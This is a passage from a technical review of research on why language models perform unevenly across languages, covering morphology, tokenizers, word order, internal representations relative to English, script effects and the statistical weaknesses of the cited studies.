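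Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that even translated texts do not allow a fair comparison, because most sentences have several good translations. In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on "Sabe jugar al ajedrez". An English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" but 18 on "Can you play chess", so which language looks harder depends on the translator. Random choices like this should largely cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a translator's habits would not.

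### Experiments with translated texts

Cotterell and colleagues trained small models on European Parliament debates in 21 languages. They compared surprisal in each language with its number of inflectional categories, such as plural or past tense. They then replaced every word with its dictionary form ("books" became "book") and trained the models again. The last two columns show bits per English character for their neural network, where lower numbers mean better prediction.

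| Language | Inflectional categories | Original words | Dictionary forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 71 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Hungarian | 94 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Lithuanian | 152 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Across the 21 languages, the correlation between the number of categories and surprisal was 0.59 with the original words and −0.13 with dictionary forms, the latter not significantly different from zero. Finnish was harder to model than English in the original text but easier once the endings were removed. Deleting the endings, however, removes both the information they carry and any difficulty the model has with them. Cotterell and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore cannot show whether Finnish text contains more to predict or the model was bad at predicting it.

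The same four researchers and a fifth then failed to reproduce the result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bibles, which brought the total to 69 languages, and estimated each language's difficulty with the formula

y_ij = n_i · exp(d_j) · exp(ε_ij)

Here y_ij is the surprisal of sentence *i* in language *j*, n_i is the amount of information in the sentence, which all its translations share, d_j is the difficulty of the language, and ε_ij is random variation. If two languages differ in difficulty by 0.1, the harder one needs about 10.5% more bits for the same content.

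In the parliamentary debates, the correlation between difficulty and the number of inflectional categories fell to about 0.1 and was not significant. Finnish had become much easier for the better-tuned models, and Mielke and colleagues suspect that outliers like it had produced the earlier correlation. German was among the hardest languages and Lithuanian among the easiest, although Lithuanian has four times as many categories. In the Bibles, neither basic word order nor a preference for prefixes or suffixes predicted difficulty.

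For models with subword tokens, the best predictor was the number of distinct words in the training text. This may still reflect morphology, because rich inflection produces many distinct words. The number of distinct words and the number of categories correlated at 0.69 in the parliamentary debates, and Mielke and colleagues concede that the original claim may be right. Their data also give some support to the objection about translators, because the difficulty of the 11 German Bibles varied about two thirds as much as that of the whole collection (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.076).

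Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020), in *Morphology Matters*, showed that the effect of morphology depends on how a program splits the text. They trained models on 145 Bibles in 92 languages and tested all 12 features that WALS classifies as morphological. They compared splitting the text into single characters, with byte-pair encoding, and with Morfessor, a program that looks for units resembling morphemes.

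| Method of splitting | Features linked to surprisal | Correlation of surprisal with number of distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0 of 12 | 0.19 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 6 of 12 | 0.80 |
| Morfessor | 4 of 12 | 0.50 |

In one Turkish verse, byte-pair encoding left *kılıçla* ("with the sword") whole, while Morfessor split it into *kılıç* (sword) and *la* (with). Park and colleagues also tested hand-written rules for splitting words in seven languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Cuzco Quechua. Models that used these rules had the lowest surprisal in all seven.

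The grammar and the verses were the same for every method, so the tokenizer influences how much morphology matters. But Morfessor only weakened the link. Character models almost removed it, but they had higher surprisal than Morfessor models in most languages, so the gap between languages may have narrowed partly because they predicted the easier languages less well. The models also trained on fewer than 17,000 verses, and rare word forms hurt prediction most when there is so little text.

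### English with a different grammar

Real languages differ in many ways at once, which makes the effect of grammar hard to isolate. Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021) avoided this problem in *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages* by changing the grammar of English. A program rearranged the subject, verb and object of English sentences, either in one fixed order or at random. In some versions it also added invented case endings, which mark who does what, as in Russian or Latin. The researchers then trained models to translate each version into ordinary French.

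They used two tests. The first used ordinary sentences from the European Parliament and was scored with BLEU. The second used reversible sentences such as "The president thanks the minister", where meaning gives no clue to who thanks whom. It was scored with RIBES, which measures how well a translation's word order matches a reference. The table shows results for their main type of network after training on 1.9 million sentence pairs.

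| Version of English | Ordinary sentences (BLEU) | Reversible sentences (RIBES) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (average of four) | 37.8 | 97.6 |
| Random order, no case endings | 37.5 | 74.1 |
| Random order, ambiguous endings | 37.3 | 84.4 |
| Random order, clear endings | 37.3 | 98.1 |

With this much data, free word order and case endings barely reduced performance, as long as the endings were clear. Among the fixed orders, putting the verb last scored about the same as normal English order (37.9 and 37.7 BLEU).

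With 100,000 sentence pairs, the fixed-order version did clearly better than the free-order version with case endings, especially on the reversible sentences. With 10,000 pairs, adding case endings to the free-order version made translation worse. Free word order also contributed, since a version with case endings and fixed order did better than one with the same endings and free order.

This is the best evidence that structure matters, since the content and amount of text were the same for every version. The disadvantage nearly disappeared with enough text, so the evidence concerns how much data a model needs. The experiment probably exaggerates the disadvantage, because the program chose an order at random, whereas speakers of free-order languages choose one for reasons such as emphasis. The models also only had to understand the altered English, not write it.

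### Mismeasured data as an explanation

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones. They found the gap in several large multilingual models and in 1,989 small single-language models that Chang and colleagues had trained in 252 languages. The gap remained after they adjusted for language family and the recorded amount of training data. They then tested three possible causes.

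Across 22 languages, Arnett and Bergen found that when tokenizers split a word, they split it at the boundary between stem and ending in 66.3% of cases in agglutinative languages and 53.3% in fusional ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tokenizers were worse at splitting agglutinative words.

Poor compression did not explain the gap either. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but token counts did not correlate with perplexity. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, while morphological type explained 10%.

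The remaining explanation was that equal amounts of training data did not contain equal amounts of content across languages. Arnett and Bergen tested this with Goldfish, a later set of single-language models whose developers had given proportionally more text to languages with a high byte premium. Average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that a language's morphological type does not make it harder to learn, and that the gap is due to mismeasured amounts of data.

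This conclusion is stronger than the result allows. The agglutinative languages still had 8% higher perplexity, and Poelman and colleagues note that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every 13 repetitions. That is too often to establish a difference, but it does not show that the two groups are equal.

Poelman and colleagues also point out that the Goldfish comparison changed the languages, tokenizers, vocabulary size and training text along with the correction for the byte premium. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A cleaner experiment would train two models per language with the same tokenizer and network, one on a standard amount of text and the other on an amount adjusted for the byte premium, and give both the same test. Each language would serve as its own control, so researchers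 would not need to compare perplexity between languages.

Poelman and colleagues also criticise the tokenizer test because it checks only the boundary between the stem and its endings. A tokenizer that splits *arabaları* into *araba* and *ları* gets a perfect score, although it has merged two endings. A tokenizer that cuts "gathered" into single letters also gets a perfect score. When they checked other boundaries, they found that tokenizers missed the ones between endings more often in almost every language they could test. These boundaries matter most in agglutinative languages.

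Their most important objection is that the byte premium may partly measure morphology, because agglutinative languages tend to have longer words, which take up more bytes. If so, giving these languages more text would compensate for the effect of morphology rather than show that it has none. Arnett and Bergen themselves mention long words as a possible contributor to the byte premium.

Poelman and colleagues propose a different explanation. They count how many different tokens can follow a given token within a word, and how evenly these continuations occur:

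η(t) = H(t) / H_max(t)

H(t) is the uncertainty about the next token in bits, and H_max(t) is its highest possible value. η ranges from 0, when the same token always follows, to 1, when all continuations are equally likely. In the European Parliament debates, the average token has 2.1 possible continuations in English (η = 0.16), 4.0 in German (η = 0.26) and 7.1 in Finnish (η = 0.37). More continuations of similar probability should make the next token harder to predict.

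They have not yet tested whether these measures predict how well models perform. Lithuanian is a possible counterexample. It has 6.3 continuations per token, about as many as agglutinative Estonian, but it was among the easiest languages to model in tests by Mielke and colleagues, who used different tokenizers. Linguists class Lithuanian as fusional, so its similarity to Estonian on this measure also shows how crude the division into fusional and agglutinative languages is.

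### The case for design choices

Shani and colleagues conclude from their survey that performance gaps rarely reflect the intrinsic difficulty of a language. In their view, the effect of morphology depends on the tokenizer and the training budget. When tokenizers break up morphemes, a model cannot easily recognise the same ending in different words, and the extra tokens use up part of the budget. Rich morphology also spreads the training signal over many rare forms. Shani and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks substantially when researchers correct for these effects.

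Shani and colleagues argue that word order and case endings are alternative ways of showing who did what to whom, and that neither is harder to model overall. In their account, models do worse on languages with many cases mainly when tokenizers break up the case endings. They also cite evidence that spoken languages convey information at similar rates. Languages with rich morphology pack more information into each word, so their words can be harder to predict without the language itself being harder to model.

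The experiment by Park and colleagues supports this view well, but a survey cannot establish the cause of the remaining gap. Grammar could still have a real effect even if a correction makes the gap smaller. Shani and colleagues rely partly on Arnett and Bergen for morphology, vocabulary and syntax, and Arnett and Bergen's correction for bytes may hide part of that effect.

The survey also misses or misreports some negative results. Shani and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has studied whether the distance between grammatically linked words affects difficulty. Mielke and colleagues tested this in 2019 and found no significant link after correcting for the number of tests. Shani and colleagues also credit them with showing that head-POS entropy, a measure of grammatical complexity, can predict difficulty better than typological features, but Mielke and colleagues found almost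 no correlation between this measure and difficulty.

### The case for an effect of grammar

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) studies models much closer to the ones people use. NLLB-200 is a dedicated translation model from Meta, and Tower+ is a large language model that Unbabel adapted for translation. The study covers seven source languages and 124 target languages, but its main analysis uses only the 52 target languages that had all the needed data, giving 364 language pairs.

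Hirak and colleagues measured translation quality with chrF++, which counts matching sequences of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Their statistical model adjusts for the source language, the amount of web text in the target language and whether the two languages share a script. It also includes two measures of the target language's grammar. Word variety, the share of distinct words in a stretch of text, tends to be high in languages with rich morphology. Head-finality is the share of phrases in which the main word comes last, as when a verb follows its object, and is high in languages such as Turkish and Japanese.

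The table shows each factor's estimated effect in chrF++ points. For factors that vary by degree, this is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

| Factor | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tower+ officially supports the target language | not included | +15.2 |
| Same script | +5.7 | +10.4 |
| More web text in the target language | +3.3 | +6.3 |
| More distant ancestry | −1.2 | not significant |
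| Greater word variety | not significant | −2.0 |
| Greater head-finality | −2.6 | −3.1 |

Of the last three factors, only head-finality was significant for both models. Hirak and colleagues also name word variety as a predictor for NLLB-200, but its effect was not significant in the full analysis (p = 0.16). Adding the two grammatical measures modestly raised the share of variation explained, from 34% to 40% for NLLB-200 and from 67% to 71% for Tower+. The number of tokens per word had no significant effect once the analysis included the other factors, which is evidence that tokenizers don't explain everything.

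Hirak and colleagues also varied the number of partial translations the program keeps at each step while searching for the most probable one. Ancestry, word variety and head-finality all predicted how much a wider search raised the probability of NLLB-200's translations, but word variety did not predict this for Tower+. None of these factors predicted how much a wider search improved the quality of NLLB-200's translations, so the practical benefit is unclear.

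The study has several weaknesses:

- **Training data.** The amount of web text is a rough stand-in for what the models trained on. Hirak and colleagues tried to reconstruct NLLB-200's training data but lacked key details, such as the amount of machine-translated text. If head-final languages had less translated text than their web presence suggests, the analysis would wrongly blame grammar.
- **Measures of morphology.** Some of the more detailed measures, such as the average number of forms per word, exist for only 33 languages. The main analysis had to use word variety instead.
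- **Comparing scores.** A chrF++ score in Turkish may not mean the same as an equal score in Spanish, just as perplexity differs in meaning between languages. Bisazza and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only translations into the same language.
- **Sample size.** Each target language appears seven times, once for each source language. The 364 pairs therefore contain only 52 separate cases of target-language grammar, and the significance tests probably overstate the certainty.

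Head-final order is also probably not difficult in itself. Bisazza and colleagues found that it did not hurt performance in their altered versions of English, and Mielke and colleagues found that basic word order did not predict difficulty. Each model in these experiments trained on a single language or a single version of English. But a multilingual model trains mostly on text in which verbs come before their objects, so it may handle head-final languages worse because they differ from the majority. If so, a model trained mainly on Japanese, Korean and Turkish should have more trouble with English order.

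The evidence does not support the claim that all languages are equally easy to learn under equal conditions. In the most tightly controlled experiment, models needed more data when a language combined free word order with case endings. The evidence for morphology as a separate cause is weaker, since its effect changes with the tokenizer and the training data. Neither kind of structure seems to limit what a well-trained model can achieve, as GPT-5.4 scored higher in Finnish and Estonian than in English in the dialogue games.

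### Words with no equivalent

Differences in vocabulary can cause problems that more data would not fully solve. English "brother" has no exact Korean equivalent, because Korean has different words for older and younger brothers, and the word for an older brother also depends on the speaker's sex. If an English sentence does not give this information, a translator has to guess. The difficulty comes from translating between these two languages, not from Korean itself. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which such gaps led to errors in translating family terms and worse answers to translated questions.

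Jung and colleagues looked for a way to detect these gaps automatically. They took Korean and English emotion adjectives, including 19 Korean and 27 English words with no single-word equivalent in the other language. For each adjective, they measured how closely a bilingual model's internal representation matched that of the nearest word in the other language. They repeated this in 4,000 set-ups for each direction, varying the model, the type of representation and the sample of words. Words without an equivalent had weaker matches on average in 94% of the set-ups from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean.

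A simple classifier based on these matches ranked a word without an equivalent above an ordinary word 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. This is accurate enough to suggest words for bilingual speakers to check, but not to replace the speakers. The test covers only one kind of word in two languages.

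## Similarity to English inside the model, and how much each cause explains

Multilingual models tend to have similar internal representations for words with the same meaning, whatever their language. The search for Korean and English words without an equivalent relied on this property. Shared representations would help explain transfer, because what a model learns about a concept from English text would also be available in Korean. Several studies suggest that these representations lie closer to English than to other languages. If so, a model might do badly in a language because its representations for that language match the English ones poorly.

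### Reading the middle layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. It turns each token into a vector, here a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector h by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token:

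p = softmax(U h)

The vectors have the same length in every layer, so researchers can also apply U to a vector from an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") for the model to translate. The final layer correctly ranked the Chinese word 花 first. But several middle layers ranked the English word "flower" first, although the prompt contained no English.

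The same pattern appeared on average across many words. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Language of the most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

An entropy of 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely. The lens can therefore decode almost nothing from the first half of the layers.

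Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because English dominated the training text. They do not conclude that the model translates into English, works out the answer and translates it back, because much of a middle-layer vector lies in directions that have no effect on the next-token scores. The lens does not show that part, which may hold information about context or the target language.

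The tokenizer may also make the middle layers look more English than they are. When the task was only to repeat a word, Chinese answers became probable as early as English ones, while for the other languages the English answer usually became probable first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

### Changing the concept without changing the language

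The logit lens shows what researchers can read from a vector, but not how the model uses it. To test how the model uses it, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. They prompted the 32-layer version of Llama 2 to translate "book" from German into Italian in one run, and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. They then copied the last token's vector from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

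| Layer at which they copied the vector | Answer in the second run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, and the two can vary separately.

This suggests that the vector for a concept C in language ℓ is roughly a sum of two parts, z_C + z_ℓ. Averaging over k languages would then leave the concept intact and blend only the language parts:

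(1/k) Σ_i (z_C + z_ℓi) = z_C + (1/k) Σ_i z_ℓi

Dumas and colleagues averaged a word's vectors over prompts in five different language pairs and inserted the result into a prompt for translation from French into Chinese. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, whereas the average should have been unusable to the model if concept and language were inseparable. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair did not have this effect, so the gain came from combining languages. They found the same improvement in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23, a model built to be multilingual.

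This is good evidence that models use concepts shared between languages, at least for simple words. It does not show that the concepts are English, or that they work equally well for abstract ideas or words that exist in only one language.

### The method affects how English a model looks

Later work weakens the case for English as a universal internal language. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied the logit lens and two other methods to the same internal vectors. The tuned lens first adjusts a vector to resemble one from the final layer. The third method ignores the vocabulary and checks which language's vectors usually lie in the same region.

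The ordinary lens made the vectors look much more English than the method based on location did, especially between the middle and the last quarter of the layers. The tuned lens pointed mostly to the language of the task, but it may be biased toward that language because it is trained to predict the final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason.

The mix of languages in the training data also matters. Bayazit and colleagues found that when models translated between languages other than English, English words remained fairly probable in the middle layers of Llama 2, less so in Aya 23, and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) cites earlier work in which a Chinese version of Llama used mainly Chinese in its middle layers. English seems to be central because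 most models train on so much of it.

Martins and Dunn also question whether the middle layers are language-neutral. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through a small Llama model. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences had vectors closer to the average for their own language than to the average for either of the others. The languages could still share concepts, because a vector can be the sum of a concept part and a language part.

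Spanish and Portuguese lay much closer to each other than to French, so the model's internal representations do partly reflect how languages are related. The smaller language's representations also seem to shift towards those of the larger one. When Martins and Dunn tested 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, the model placed them nearer to Spanish from the fourth layer onwards.

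### Facts that do not carry across scripts

If models attached every fact to a concept shared across languages, a model that had learned a fact from Serbian text could also give it in English. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested this with two sets of questions about local facts that each probably appear in only one or a few of the training languages. They asked five open-weight reasoning models the questions both in the language of the fact and in other languages. Their analysis adjusts for the model, the language of the fact, and how well the model reads the language of the question.

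When the two languages shared a script, a correct answer was 12.1 points more likely in the first set of questions and 13.3 points more likely in the second. Once the analysis included script, sharing a language family made no significant difference, and neither did being the same language. The script effects are large, because the three models with detailed results answered only about 21% to 28% of the first set correctly.

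Names are a likely cause. The name of a Serbian monastery has no English translation, and its Cyrillic and Latin spellings share no tokens. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues began each model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. As a control, they used the same opening words without the name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first set.

| Model | Different script, without name | Different script, with name | Same script, without name | Same script, with name |
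|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

Supplying the original name helped more when the scripts differed. For Qwen3-235B, it reduced the gap between the two groups of questions from 6.6 to 4.1 points, so matching names explains some of the gap but not most of it. Even that part may not entirely reflect a weakness in the model. Many rare names have no agreed spelling in another script, so a translated question may be unclear, and supplying the original name would clarify the question as well as help the model.

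Bandarkar and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. Qwen3-30B's score rose from 18.1% to 18.9% overall and from 15.1% to 16.3% on questions in non-Latin scripts. The gains are small, but they show that the model already had some knowledge it had failed to retrieve.

All five models wrote their reasoning almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. Reasoning in a common language evidently does not give a model access to everything it has learned in other languages.

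### Measuring the language gap

Script, family, training data and similarity to English all vary together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. The most ambitious attempt to separate them is *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open-weight models, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. It classes nine of the benchmarks as "understanding", mainly multiple-choice knowledge questions, and six as "reasoning", which includes mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension.

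The models largely agreed on which languages were hard. Scores also rose with resource level on the scale of Joshi and colleagues, here as average percentages across all seven models:

| Resource class | Understanding | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 52.7 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 54.2 | 66.7 | 60.4 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 69.6 |

From class 1 to class 5, scores nearly double on reasoning but rise by only 57% on understanding, although Uppadhyay and colleagues write that they nearly double in both groups. Their appendix lists English as the only language in class 5, whereas Joshi and colleagues put seven languages there, including Japanese. If the appendix is right, the bottom row is just the English score. The averages also depend partly on which benchmarks cover which languages.

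To separate languages from models and benchmarks, they treat each score as a sum:

score = μ + τ_t + α_ℓ + u_m + ε

Here μ is the overall average, τ_t is how easy benchmark *t* is, u_m is how strong model *m* is, and ε is random variation. The term α_ℓ is how far language *ℓ* scores above or below the score expected for that model and benchmark. Its standard deviation, σ_α, measures the typical size of the language gap. It is 7.8 points on understanding (90% interval 6.4 to 9.2) and 8.8 points on reasoning (7.2 to 10.7).

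They then add what is known about each language before anyone runs a model: its resource class, script, family, and distances from English in syntax, sounds and geography. The share explained is the reduction in the variance of α_ℓ:

R² = 1 − (σ_α with features / σ_α without features)²

| | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical deviation without features | 7.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Typical deviation with features | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
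| Share of variance explained | 79% | 92% |
| 90% interval | 57–93% | 73–99% |

Because variance is based on squared deviations, these percentages look larger than the reduction measured in points. On understanding, the features explain 79% of the variance but reduce the typical deviation by only 55%. The figures cover only open-weight models and provide little evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

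### The effect of similarity to English

A fuller version of the analysis adds fertility and representational similarity to English. Uppadhyay and colleagues measure this similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), using sentences that people had translated into many languages. For each sentence, they average the model's middle-layer vectors into one. CKA then compares two tables, K for English and L for the other language, which record how similar each sentence is to every other sentence in the same language. After centring both tables, so that their rows and columns average zero, the standard formula is

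CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² · Σ_ij L_ij²)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It is high if, for example, two sentences about football lie close together in English and far from one about the weather, and the Yoruba translations of all three are arranged in the same way. CKA compares only the relations between sentences, so it can be high even if the Yoruba vectors lie in a different region from the English ones.

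The next table shows how many points each feature adds when it rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English (CKA) | +6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | +9.4 (7.4 to 11.6) |
| Resource class | +2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) | +3.7 (0.2 to 7.0) |
| Syntactic distance from English | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.0) | +2.5 (−1.5 to 7.0) |
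| Distance from English in sounds | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.0) | +0.7 (−1.2 to 3.0) |
| Geographic distance from English | −1.1 (−4.1 to 2.0) | −0.7 (−4.4 to 3.0) |
| Fertility | −2.1 (−5.0 to 0.5) | −5.1 (−11.2 to 0.7) |

Similarity to English has by far the clearest effect. In 12 languages, mostly Indian, each standard deviation of similarity also predicted scores 5.3 points higher for the quality of translations and summaries. None of the distances had a clear effect of its own.

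The variation that remains after accounting for these features comes mostly from the models:

| Source of remaining variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Differences between models in the effect of fertility | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model and language in combination | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark and language in combination | 3.6% | 4.3% |
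| Language | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Unexplained | 6.3% | 13.8% |

Language matters more than its low share suggests, because the features have already accounted for most of its effect. The model's share on understanding is high partly because of the choice of models, whose average scores ranged from 35% to 74%. On reasoning, a model that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another, so a single average for multilingual reasoning hides these differences. The particular combination of model and language typically shifts scores by about 5 points in ways that none of the features predict. Uppadhyay and colleagues suspect that undisclosed differences in training data cause these shifts.

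### What the explained share leaves open

Grammar may still matter even though typological distance shows no clear effect, because family and script already carry much of the same information. Telugu, for example, belongs to a non-European family, has its own script, differs from English in word order and has relatively little text online, so any of these four traits could explain a low score equally well. Qian and Scherrer found a similar overlap in translation. For one 32-billion-parameter model, translation quality correlated at 0.67 with their proxy for the amount of training text and at −0.59 with the syntactic distance between the two languages.

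Many of the family and script categories also contain few languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues report the number of categories inconsistently, as 7 scripts and 8 families in one place, 15 and 17 in another, and about 18 and 19 in a third. They also give the number of languages as 63 in some places and 54 in others. When only one language in the sample uses a script, the effect attributed to that script can include anything unusual about the language, such as a badly translated benchmark.

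With 18 scripts and 19 families, the analysis would have to estimate 35 category effects from 63 languages. An ordinary regression with 35 meaningless categories would, on average, "explain" about 56% of the variation by chance. The method used here corrects for some of this, and the wide interval on understanding reflects the uncertainty. But the method failed completely on translation and summarising, where nine of the ten scripts had only one language each. Adding the features there increased the typical language deviation from 1.4 to 30.4 points.

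A convincing check would predict scores for languages, or whole families, left out of the analysis. Uppadhyay and colleagues come close to this with a second method, based on decision trees, which predicted scores to within about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. However, they withheld each test language's scores only on the benchmark being predicted, so the method could still infer how hard the language was from its scores on other benchmarks.

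### Similarity as a result of training data

Uppadhyay and colleagues call similarity to English the "most robust single lever" for improving performance, but acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Calling it a lever implies that raising the similarity would raise the scores. More training text in a language could instead produce both higher similarity and better answers.

Their own figures fit this explanation. Without similarity in the analysis, the effect of resource class is 3.8 points on understanding and 5.7 on reasoning. Adding similarity reduces it to 2.2 and 3.7, so their effects partly overlap. Resource class is also a crude measure, with only five levels, and each language has the same class for every model. Similarity varies by model as well as by language, so it may pick up differences in training data that resource class misses. English's similarity to itself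 is 1 by definition, so including English strengthens the correlation without adding evidence about other languages.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also links similarity to data. It compared internal vectors for mathematics problems in English and in other languages, and found that the similarity was consistently higher for languages with more resources.

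Sakajo and colleagues found that how similar other languages are to English inside a model depends on the measure. In two multilingual models, the cosine similarity between the average vectors for English and each of seven other languages was close to 0.9 in the middle layers. These languages included Guarani and Jinghpaw, from which the models could barely translate. The researchers also linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree based on the distances between their vectors, and counted the changes needed to turn one language's tree into another's. By this measure, German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were fairly close to English, despite their different families and scripts, while Guarani, Jinghpaw and Aranese were further away. Aranese is a Romance language written in the Latin alphabet and is typologically close to English, so a lack of training text is the likelier reason for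 its distance.

None of this rules out similarity as a cause. More text in a language may improve performance partly by making the model's representations of that language more like those of English, which would make knowledge from English text easier to use. To test this, researchers would have to vary the similarity while keeping the amount of text in the language the same, and measure whether scores change with it.

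### Related languages are not independent evidence

Spanish, Portuguese and Italian inherited much of their grammar and vocabulary from Latin. They also use the same alphabet and have plenty of text online. Good results in all three therefore provide little more evidence about the effect of any one of these features than good results in Spanish alone. A regression that treats them as three independent cases will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

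A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that *n* related ones are worth when estimating their average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of related languages. With 20 Indo-European languages and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The 20 languages would provide about as much information as two unrelated ones.

The problem is most serious for features that related languages share, such as word order. The amount of text can vary widely within a family, so comparisons between related languages, such as Irish and English in the dialogue games, are more informative about the effect of data quantity. Including family as a category, as Uppadhyay and colleagues do, largely limits the analysis to such comparisons but leaves little variation for estimating the effect of typological distance.

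Seven models' scores for Telugu still provide only one example of its grammar, because repeated measurements do not increase the number of languages. The regressions of Hirak and colleagues have the same limitation.

### A model trained mostly on Chinese

In most models, English has the most training text and is also the language from which distance is measured, so studying these models alone cannot separate the effect of training data from the effect of distance. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) separated the two effects in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* by adding a model trained mostly on Chinese.

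The study used brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. It tested how well each language model's internal vectors for the text predicted the listeners' brain activity. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the scans. Two of the models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, have the same size and design but were trained on different text.

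| Model | Main training language | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English, about 90% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese, about 55% | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | multilingual | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| XLM-R Large | multilingual | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2 matched English listeners better than Chinese ones, but Baichuan2 did the opposite. If distance from English weakened a model's representations whatever its training, both models should have matched English listeners better. The advantage of English in LLaMA-2 therefore comes mainly from its training data.

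Distance from the main training language might still matter. In the Grambank database, French differs from Chinese in 44% of recorded grammatical features and English differs from Chinese in 48%, so if only distance mattered, Baichuan2 should do slightly better in French than in English. It did slightly worse in French, perhaps because it had trained on more English than French. In the two multilingual models, scores hardly varied between languages.

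The study's title is a stronger rejection of typology than its results support. For the English-dominated models, distance and training share correlated at 0.89, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. After adjusting for training share, Guo and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.34 between distance and the match with brain activity. The corresponding correlation for training share was −0.47. Taken literally, the minus sign would mean that more text in a language makes the match worse, which contradicts the main result, so they may have coded training share in reverse.

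With only three languages, neither figure is reliable. The ordinary test, which counts all the participants, gave a p-value below 0.005 for the effect of distance. Resampling whole languages instead gave 0.031 and a much wider interval, but this is also a rough estimate because three languages allow only ten different samples. Guo and colleagues therefore call the effect of distance a descriptive pattern and recommend at least ten languages for a proper test. The data for each language also came from a different scanning site, and a match with brain activity does not measure accuracy on a benchmark.

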